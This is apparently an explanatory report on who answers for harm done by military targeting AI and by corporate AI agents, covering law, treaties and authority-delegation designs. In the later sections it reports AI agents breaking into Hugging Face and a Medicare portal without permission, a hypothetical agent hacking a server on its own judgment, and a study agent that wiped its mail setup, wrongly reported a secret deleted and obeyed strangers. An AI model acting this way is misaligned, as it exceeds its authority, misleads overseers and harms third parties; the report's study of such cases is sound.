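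A commander could still be directly liable for their own recklessness, for example if they approved strikes knowing that nobody had verified the targets. After Minab, a commander who knows that staff have mistaken Maven for a check on old intelligence, and who changes nothing, would find it harder to call the next strike an honest mistake. But neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so any trial in the near future would probably be American.

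American military law has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, for which negligence is enough. Commanders can also issue reprimands without a trial. After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its personnel administratively and charged nobody with a crime. Anyone involved in the Minab strike seems likely to face similar discipline at most.

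### Who pays

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders or make mistakes, and it owes reparation for unlawful harm. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual. State responsibility fits Minab much better than criminal law does, because the failures occurred in different offices of one government.

Making the government pay is difficult because an international court normally needs the state's consent to hear a case, and national courts seldom hear claims over another state's military operations. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, which had a highly automated combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million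 without admitting liability.

Families also sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's combat system in American courts. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the law bars claims arising from combat, and it applied the bar to the manufacturers as well. A similar claim against Palantir would face the same obstacle. White's family had even less chance against the government, since American service members and their families generally cannot sue it for deaths in service. In Florida, the threat of a verdict gave Tesla a reason to make Autopilot safer. Companies that sell targeting software to the military face much less of that pressure, so the demand for safer products has to come from the military.

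### Appropriate or meaningful control

American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. For a battery facing a hundred missiles, it may mean deciding when to switch the automatic mode on and off.

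The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot has an automatic mode for this kind of job. The exemption is understandable, but Patriot's record suggests that familiar defensive systems can need as much scrutiny as new ones.

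Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. No treaty defines the phrase, but it sets a minimum, whereas an "appropriate" level of control can be lowered to suit the weapon. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a test in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have effective control through the weapon's design and their own training. The tactical director in 2003 fails this test because they gave an order without realising what it would do. Whoever approved the Minab strike also fails it, because they did not know what the target was.

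The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a more demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The whole system, including the people in it, must respond to the morally relevant facts, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the technology can do and their own responsibility for it. Nothing in the process at Minab responded to one such fact, the presence of children.

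The US standard may be about to loosen. Trump's memo of June 2026 ordered an updated directive that takes account of AI's growing abilities. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports Bloomberg's finding that the Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. A new chapter describes a move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor it. According to the chapter, the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be accurate, since the chapter concerns the future, but it proposes more of the kind of supervision that people have been bad at in Patriot batteries and self-driving cars.

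### The argument over a treaty

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Supporters of a new treaty argue that existing law judges an attack by what people knew and intended, but the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. An inspector could check a weapon's settings against limits on its targets, area and duration of operation, so such limits would be easier to enforce than a duty to act reasonably. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get autonomous weapons that target people.

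Opponents answer that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. They can also point out that Patriot's automatic mode saves lives against missile attacks, and that a ban would bind careful armies while others ignored it. Existing law also covered blinding lasers before states banned them under the same convention, which weakens the first argument. The point about defence is sound, but it only justifies an exception, and the ICRC's proposals would restrict weapons aimed at missiles without banning them. The most serious doubt is whether rivals would comply, and it applies to most arms treaties.

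An expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on 4 September 2026. Its draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026), which combines the American wording with the campaigners'. The convention's review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with the draft. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

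The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008, but a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the weapons it was meant to address.

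Even a strong treaty would probably not have prevented the Minab strike, because the draft covers systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, while Maven only helps people choose targets. To prevent similar strikes, states would need rules on how recent the intelligence behind a target must be and who has to check it.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen two days before the conference ended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major" military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's state news agency gave a vaguer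 account, saying Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. The war on Iran would have met Bessent's standard, because people ordered it and approved its targets. Neither government has explained how much involvement is enough, which operations count as major, or how each would check the other's compliance.

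## Who answers when a company's AI agent acts: from Air Canada's chatbot to the 2026 breaches

At Minab, people at least approved the target beforehand. Companies now give AI agents a goal, a login and sometimes a payment card, and let them choose their own steps without anyone approving each one. When an agent causes harm, courts have readily rejected the excuse that the software acted by itself, but they have much less guidance on whether the developer, the deployer or the customer should be held responsible.

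### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted this, stating that Air Canada would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and spent months asking for a refund. An employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

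In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That phrase was his reading of the airline's case, though later commentary often attributes it to Air Canada, as a Singaporean government technology chief does in *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column in The Business Times. The airline's argument was broader, since it would also have covered what human staff told customers.

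To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him misleading information, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

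The ruling does not bind other courts, and it rested on thin evidence. Rivers could find carelessness because the chatbot's answer was wrong and Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of care or information about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show thorough testing might do better. Still, a German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that letting companies disown their software's mistakes would reward them for replacing staff with it.

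### An order for 200 cases

Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, but newer agents also buy things. Suppose Dana, who runs a café in Ohio, asks an employee to order 20 cases of oat milk at $40 each, and the employee orders 200. The bill is $8,000 instead of $800, and the supplier won't take the milk back.

Agency law distinguishes between actual and apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, so the employee had it for 20 cases. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, based on what the principal said or did. If Dana has always let this employee place orders, the supplier can probably hold her to all 200. Dana could then claim against the employee for ignoring her instructions, though she might not recover much.

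Dana would also have to pay for any harm the employee carelessly caused at work, unless she could show that the employee was pursuing their own purposes, which judges call a "frolic".

Now suppose that Dana gave the task to an AI agent. It is not her agent in law. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and the agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Software can't agree to anything or owe a duty. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can bind its user to a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. The Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's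 automated system, but here Dana's own system made the mistake, so she probably owes the $8,000.

The law firm Dickinson Wright concludes that calling software a tool works against companies, because a tool, unlike an employee, cannot act outside its job for its own purposes. That is right for contracts, but the label can help companies in accident cases. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer was careful, whereas a tool's owner generally pays only if the owner was careless. Someone harmed by a company's software may therefore have to prove more than someone harmed by its staff.

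Dana also loses her claim against the employee. She can only turn to the company that supplied the software, a party with no equivalent in ordinary agency. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that an AI agent follows its user's instructions within the limits and standing instructions its developer has set.

She might escape the contract if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. But the supplier may use software too, in which case perhaps nobody there knew about the mistake. In a Singaporean case, *Quoine v B2C2*, a glitch led a trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The judges looked at the programmer's state of mind and held that the exchange should not have cancelled the trades. The Business Times notes that this approach worked because the program did exactly what its programmer had told it to. An AI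 sales agent may accept an order that its programmers never imagined, so a court would learn very little from their state of mind about whether anyone recognised the mistake.

### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got into the computer systems of Hugging Face and Services Australia without permission. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia is the agency responsible for a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

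| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Task OpenAI had set | A test of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced | Research on public medical spending, as an internal test |
| What the agents reached | Hugging Face's internal systems | Public and non-public files, but apparently no patient records |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, which contained the intrusion | OpenAI, in a review almost eight weeks later |
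| Who disclosed it | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI to the agency on 10 September; the prime minister to the public on 24 September |
| What followed | OpenAI helped to investigate and repair the damage | OpenAI gave technical help; the government set up a task force |

OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user in both cases, so nobody had to work out which of several companies should answer. Even so, neither breach has publicly led to a penalty or compensation.

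Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and he praised the company's help in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He has no plans to sue, The Indian Express reports, but he told CBS that he feared attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable. Hugging Face may have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI, but its decision means that the most obvious claimant is not taking the case to court.

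The Australian government was angrier, largely about the delay. OpenAI gave notice by emailing a public mailbox 84 days after the breach and 30 days after finding it, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government did not know about the intrusion until then, so it could not have called anyone to account sooner. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", and that the task force will consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether the law is adequate. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wants to know why the government's own systems missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

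Other companies besides OpenAI had similar incidents. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, and that two of them had not noticed. Meta said that an outside testing company had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is suing OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general is suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a wider case about the safety of OpenAI's products.

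### Foreseeability and intent

To win a negligence claim, the victim of a breach would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact events. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack when the models got into Hugging Face, so unwanted hacking was an obvious risk. It is harder to argue that anyone in June should have expected a search for health statistics to end in a break-in.

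Each disclosure makes the next breach more foreseeable, so the earliest victims have the weakest claims. They may also have few recoverable losses. The Medicare breach exposed aggregate statistics and file names, and the main cost was probably the investigation. Courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

Hacking laws usually require intent, and they do not depend on foreseeability. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. OpenAI evidently did not mean its models to enter either system, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program intrudes. Mondaq suggests that a company could be liable under a recklessness provision if it switched off safeguards and left its models connected to the outside. But that provision also requires intentional access, and recklessness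 applies only to the resulting damage. A prosecutor would still have to show that somebody meant to get in.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that legislators had written the intent requirement with human perpetrators in mind. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so they would pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault.

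### Whose permission counts: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A shopping agent may have permission from its user but not from the shop, whereas OpenAI's agents had nobody's permission to enter the systems they breached. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI out of the store. It also objected that the assistant did not identify itself. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had.

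In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, ordered Perplexity to stop its AI assistant from entering users' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and that the CFAA required Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit overturned her order in August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so they did not decide whose permission prevails.

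The judges relied on how the product works. The browser on the user's own computer fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges also interpreted the CFAA narrowly because it is a criminal law, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices.

Under this reasoning, much depends on where a program runs, since Perplexity's servers help work out the assistant's steps. If an agent ran in its developer's data centre and loaded Amazon's pages from there, a court might decide that the developer had accessed them. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them, which allows for that possibility. They also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does.

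The ruling makes it hard for Amazon to use hacking law to keep users' agents out, but Amazon can still ban agents in its terms of service and could close the account of any customer who ignores the ban. If an agent's visit legally counts as the user's own, the user is also the obvious person to blame when it goes wrong.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI would be the one that accessed Hugging Face's systems, because it was the only user of its own models. That reasoning would not settle whether OpenAI did so intentionally.

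### Who should bear Dana's $7,200

Dana's unwanted 180 cases cost her $7,200. Her contract with the agent's provider may determine who bears that loss, at least between the two of them. One of the largest AI companies, which Dickinson Wright does not name, now has commercial terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under those terms, Dana would bear the whole loss.

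This has some merit, because Dana chose to delegate and could have set a spending cap, and technical limits on an agent's permissions are becoming more precise. But the provider can test the model and change how it processes a number, which Dana cannot do. The provider could also make the agent ask for confirmation before placing an order ten times larger than usual.

Her credit card may not help either. American law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but defines unauthorised use as use by another person without actual, implied or apparent authority. The bank could argue that Dana gave the card details to the software herself, and that software is not a person. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases that customers do not want. A voluntary promise from Visa could protect Dana better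 than the present law.

European law is more generous for some kinds of harm, but not for purely financial loss. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Developers must compensate people harmed by defects without proof of fault, and cannot use their terms to avoid liability. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. If Dana's café were in Lyon, she could not claim for the milk under the directive, though she could claim if a defective agent had destroyed her family photos.

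The European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over a company's fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that the fault had caused what the AI did. It could have helped with financial losses where national law allows such claims. Dana would still have had to prove that the provider was at fault, and the presumption would have been harder to get for an ordinary shopping agent than for a high-risk system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

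Strict liability for financial losses would solve Dana's problem. It would also give companies a reason to test their agents, because a company with a well-tested agent would have to pay less often. The column in The Business Times argues that companies would have no incentive to test, since one that tested its agent thoroughly would face the same exposure as one that released a half-finished one. But suppose two companies' agents each make a million purchases, and the tested agent gets 100 badly wrong while the other gets 1,000. At $7,200 each, the first company owes $720,000 and the second $7.2 million. The first could spend almost $6.5 million on testing and still pay less in total.

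A better objection is that customers would become careless if somebody else paid for their badly written instructions. Courts could deal with this by reducing the compensation when the customer was partly at fault, as the jury did with Tesla's share in Florida. The provider's logs would show whether Dana had typed 20 or 200.

### Who should pay for a break-in

Suppose that while comparing prices that afternoon, Dana's agent got into the password-protected accounts of a second supplier, which then spent $6,000 investigating and repairing the damage. This supplier never signed the provider's terms, so those terms cannot stop it from suing the provider. The new EU directive would not help the supplier, because it compensates only individuals.

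Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on such cases in May 2026. In one example, retold by The Business Times, a user asks an agent to book a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's information. Its reasoning log shows that it would normally have asked her first, but had decided she was asleep and the class might fill up. The cause could be her instruction, the deployer's safety rules or the model's training, and the people whose data leaked would struggle to find out which. The paper does not prescribe one answer, so it would help a court ask the right questions about Dana's agent, but the second supplier could not learn from it whom to sue.

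Two American senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, have proposed a more definite rule, though it covers only hacking, not mistaken orders. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026, would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. After the summer's disclosures, few developers of capable agents could deny having reason to know. A case against the provider of Dana's agent would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as in negligence law, but with criminal penalties also possible.

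Dana could also be liable under the bill, depending on whose recklessness counts. MeriTalk describes the bill as covering operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage, whereas Roll Call describes liability for reckless deployment. If Dana herself has to be reckless, she is probably safe, because she only wanted to buy milk. If the agent's behaviour could count as reckless, she could face a criminal charge for choosing a popular product, which would put her in a moral crumple zone. Congress should specify that the operator must be reckless. The bill is not yet law, and President Trump has opposed further AI regulation.

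Another approach keeps existing law but changes how courts find intent. The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, point out that courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. They separate an agent's status, meaning whether it is a legal person, from attribution, meaning whose act the law takes its conduct to be. An article on Mondaq lists five factors that they would use to decide whether to treat the conduct as intentional:

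- how far the agent went beyond what a person had directed
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles
- whether its designers built it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether the setting was high-risk or the people involved were vulnerable

Dana's agent went well beyond her request and got past a password, so the first two factors favour treating the break-in as intentional. That might help the second supplier with a civil claim under the CFAA, which requires a loss of at least $5,000. But the factors do not determine whether the intention belongs to Dana or the provider. The comparison with companies is also limited, because a court that attributes intent to a company usually relies on an employee who had that intent, and here no human did. Attributing an intention that nobody had seems acceptable for deciding who pays, but not for sending someone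 to prison.

California took a more modest step with Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else shares the blame. If Dana's case arose in California, the provider could not defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own, though it could argue that Dana was partly to blame.

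### Dogs and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, base their model on medieval English animal law. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. They call low-risk systems with an owner Pomeranians and dangerous ones pit bulls. Low-risk systems without an owner are foxes, which society mostly tolerates, and dangerous ones are wolves.

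Dana's agent would be hard to classify as a Pomeranian or a pit bull, because it seemed harmless when she gave it a shopping list but later broke into the second supplier's accounts. Its owner could be Dana, who gave it the task, or the provider, which trained it. The dog comparison is more useful on the question of knowledge. Under the old common law, a dog's keeper was liable for a bite, without proof of carelessness, if they already knew the dog was dangerous. On that basis the provider is the better candidate for owner, since it knows far more than Dana about what its agents have done before.

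Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags", standard data identifying an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities. Hugging Face went public without knowing whose agent had attacked it, and Australia learned of its breach only when OpenAI wrote. With a tag, both would have known whom to ask, unless the agent had removed it. But a tag would also let Amazon recognise and exclude a rival's shopping agent, as it wanted to do with Perplexity's. Lawmakers who require tags will have to decide when a platform may turn away an agent that its own customer has sent.

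### Making the software a legal person

Some people would go further and hold the agent itself legally responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never adopted the idea. Weinstock suggests treating autonomous agents somewhat like corporations when nobody can trace them to a human. Krook considers holding agents responsible for their own crimes but finds the idea impractical, and Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument".

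A corporation can pay damages because it owns things. If Dana's agent were a legal person with no money, the second supplier could sue it, win and collect nothing. A provider might welcome this, because it could put a little money in the agent's name and let the agent be liable for claims that would otherwise reach the provider. Rivers thought Air Canada was arguing for that position.

Weinstock's proposal includes industry-funded insurance pools and government compensation funds, which would do more for victims than the legal status itself. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that a panel in Washington in October 2026 also discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. A pool could pay the second supplier its $6,000 without anyone having to decide whether software can be a person. Deciding how much each company should pay in would be harder,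 since developers whose agents carry tags would object to covering damage done by untraceable agents.

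## Proposals for writing down what an agent may do

Dana asked for 20 cases of oat milk, but her agent was able to order 200 because nothing checked the order against her request. During 2026, engineers published many proposals for recording an agent's authority in a form that software can check before each action. If a limit of $800 had been recorded, a payment system could have refused the $8,000 order. The same records would also let an investigator trace an action to whoever permitted it.

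### Capability, role and authority

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can technically do, the role someone has assigned to it, and the authority its principal has given it. A language model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to write a valid order and send it to a broker. The instruction makes this less likely, but to prevent it, something outside the model has to check the order before it reaches the broker.

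Roles are also too coarse to serve as limits. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two engineering agents, one summarising a document and the other repairing a live system. If permissions depend only on role, both agents get the same access.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a grant of authority state the resource, the permitted operation, any limit on value, the expiry date, whether the agent may pass the authority on, and which actions need approval. Dana's grant would let the agent buy oat milk from one supplier, for up to $800, until Friday. She would make her request in ordinary language, and software would turn it into a record for her to review. This step could also go wrong, since a model that misread 20 as 200 might write a limit of $8,000. But Dana is more likely to spot a wrong number on a confirmation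 screen than to catch the order on its way to the supplier.

The same agent product can run with different levels of authority. *AuthorityLens* (2026) notes that the coding agent Codex can run in a mode that asks the user for approval, a mode that handles approvals for the user, or a mode with full access. An investigator would need to know which mode was on as well as which product was used.

### The containment rule

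Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents. Most of the proposals apply the same rule to this, which is that a sub-agent's authority must be a subset of its delegator's. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) breaks the rule into four conditions:

- The sub-agent has no permission that the delegator lacks.
- Its scope is no wider. "Read customer case 123", for example, fits inside "read all support records".
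- Its budget is no larger than what the delegator has left. If there are several sub-agents, their budgets together must fit.
- Its authority ends no later than the delegator's.

No link in a delegation chain can add authority, so the last agent can never have more than the first. Under *AgentCap* (2026), a request to pass on more authority than the delegator has is invalid. A sub-agent that needs more authority must get it from someone else entitled to grant it.

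Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give the example of Alice, who lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. Suppose the agent passes $10,000 to a sub-agent, which spends $12,000. Software called a gateway sits between the sub-agent and the market and checks each order against the grants.

| Record | What it contains | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's grant to the agent | $50,000, 1–31 March | Total spending stayed within Alice's limit |
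| The agent's grant to the sub-agent | $10,000, 1–31 March | The agent delegated properly; the sub-agent overspent by $2,000 |
| The sub-agent's orders | Two orders of $6,000, a moment apart | The second order broke the limit |
| The gateway's decisions | Approved both | The gateway failed to enforce the limit |

The agent's grant to the sub-agent shows which of them exceeded its authority. If the grant had been for $12,000, the sub-agent would have stayed within its authority. If it had been for $60,000, the agent would have tried to delegate more authority than it had, and the gateway should have rejected the grant itself.

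Each $6,000 order was below the $10,000 limit, so a gateway that checked both before recording either would have let both through. The gateway's log points to a person or company that can be asked to pay, so Alice's best claim may be against whoever ran the gateway. *Provable Authority* (2026) avoids such double approvals by reserving the money first. When an agent wants to pay a $3,800 invoice, a ledger sets aside $3,800 before authorising the payment, so no other order can use the same money.

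Cancelling a grant is harder than making one. If Alice withdraws her permission on 10 March, an order approved before then may still be waiting in a queue. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority, so that the gateway rejects an order approved under version 41 once version 42 is in force, but has tested this only with a simulated broker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a sub-agent may also keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started it. Grants that expire after an hour or a day limit the damage but need frequent renewal.

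Containment also doesn't cover people outside the chain. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) objects that in one such scheme, anyone with permission to use some data can start a chain of delegation, and the data's owner has no separate say. Dana could sign a flawless grant letting her agent shop on Amazon even if Amazon never agreed to it.

### Credentials that name an owner

Ramil and colleagues use digital signatures so that an investigator can trace a grant of permission to the person who made it. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Each agent has its own key and carries two kinds of signed credential. One names the human owner who is accountable for the agent, and the other states what the agent may do and between which dates. Because these are separate, an agent's permission to trade, for example, can expire or be revoked while its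 owner stays the same.

This would serve much the same purpose as the "dog tags" Weinstock proposed. A website could turn away any agent without a credential, but an intruder that never presented one would stay anonymous.

The credential also does not prove which model is using the key. Ramil and colleagues therefore propose recording a fingerprint of the model and monitoring its behaviour for changes, such as slower responses. They acknowledge that this would not detect a substitute model that behaved enough like the original.

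*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines an agent's owner as whoever keeps it running and can shut it down, and its principal as whoever it acts for. For example, a software company may own an agent that acts for a customer. Ferreira would make the principal answerable for the agent's behaviour while the permission lasts, and the owner responsible when there is no principal. This rule is clear, but it seems to make Dana answer for a break-in that she did not want and that only the provider could have trained the agent to avoid. A court could also ignore the arrangement, because a signed credential does not override the law on negligence or defective products.

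### Intelligent AI Delegation

Identifying the parties does not establish what they owe each other. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader design. It defines delegation as a series of decisions that settle who does a task, transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, clarify roles and intentions, and give the parties reasons to trust each other.

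Suppose agent A gives a task to B, which passes part of it to C. A may be unable to inspect C's work, so B checks it and sends A a signed report. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims compensation from B, and B claims it from C. Because B still has to answer for C's work, "transfer" is a slightly misleading word for what happens to accountability.

In a long chain of delegation, the person at the top can't be expected to audit every agent below. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Alice's agent would have to accept full liability for the sub-agent's trades or ask her before handing over the $10,000.

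In practice, the company behind the agent would have to give the guarantee. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that whoever takes on a task should put up a bond. A $2,000 bond would have covered what Alice's sub-agent overspent, but not a fall in the value of what it bought.

A human trader placing an order knows that breaking a limit could mean losing their job. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that an AI agent has no such stake, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. A company that is liable for its agent therefore has to put controls in place before the agent acts. DeBardeleben mainly recommends that the process proposing an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it.

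Tomašev and colleagues would also have agents delegate only work whose results someone can verify, and split up any task whose results no one can. This suits computer code, which can be run against tests, but it is harder to see how to split the handling of a customer's complaint into parts that can be checked as right or wrong. The researchers present their additions to existing protocols as illustrations, so nobody yet knows how well the whole design would work.

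### How agents treated owners and strangers

The proposals assume that an agent's principal is the one directing it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when other people can also talk to the agent. They set up six agents, each with an owner and its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts and lasting memory, and could use a chat server and run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, often trying to make them misbehave.

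The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox.

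The agents refused some requests, including one to help fake an email. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, not measuring how often they occur, and they had given the agents very broad access. Models have improved a great deal since then. The study shows that such failures were possible in early 2026 but not how common they are now.

Its explanation is still useful for designing permissions. The agents could not reliably track whom they served and who else their actions would affect, so they tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken last. People treated the owner as responsible, but the agents did not reliably act as if they answered to the owner. Shapira and colleagues conclude that under current designs, responsibility is neither clear nor enforceable.

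Recorded limits would have prevented some of this. If Ash's grant had not covered its email settings, a gateway could have blocked the wipe. The list of emails is a harder case, because an email assistant needs permission to read the inbox. A gateway that checked only for that permission would have allowed the request. It would also have to check on whose behalf the agent was reading, using a source other than the agent, which had just been persuaded to help a stranger.

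### When nobody has time to check

Many of these designs send difficult decisions to a person. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that this fails once agents produce decisions faster than people can understand them. They define a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

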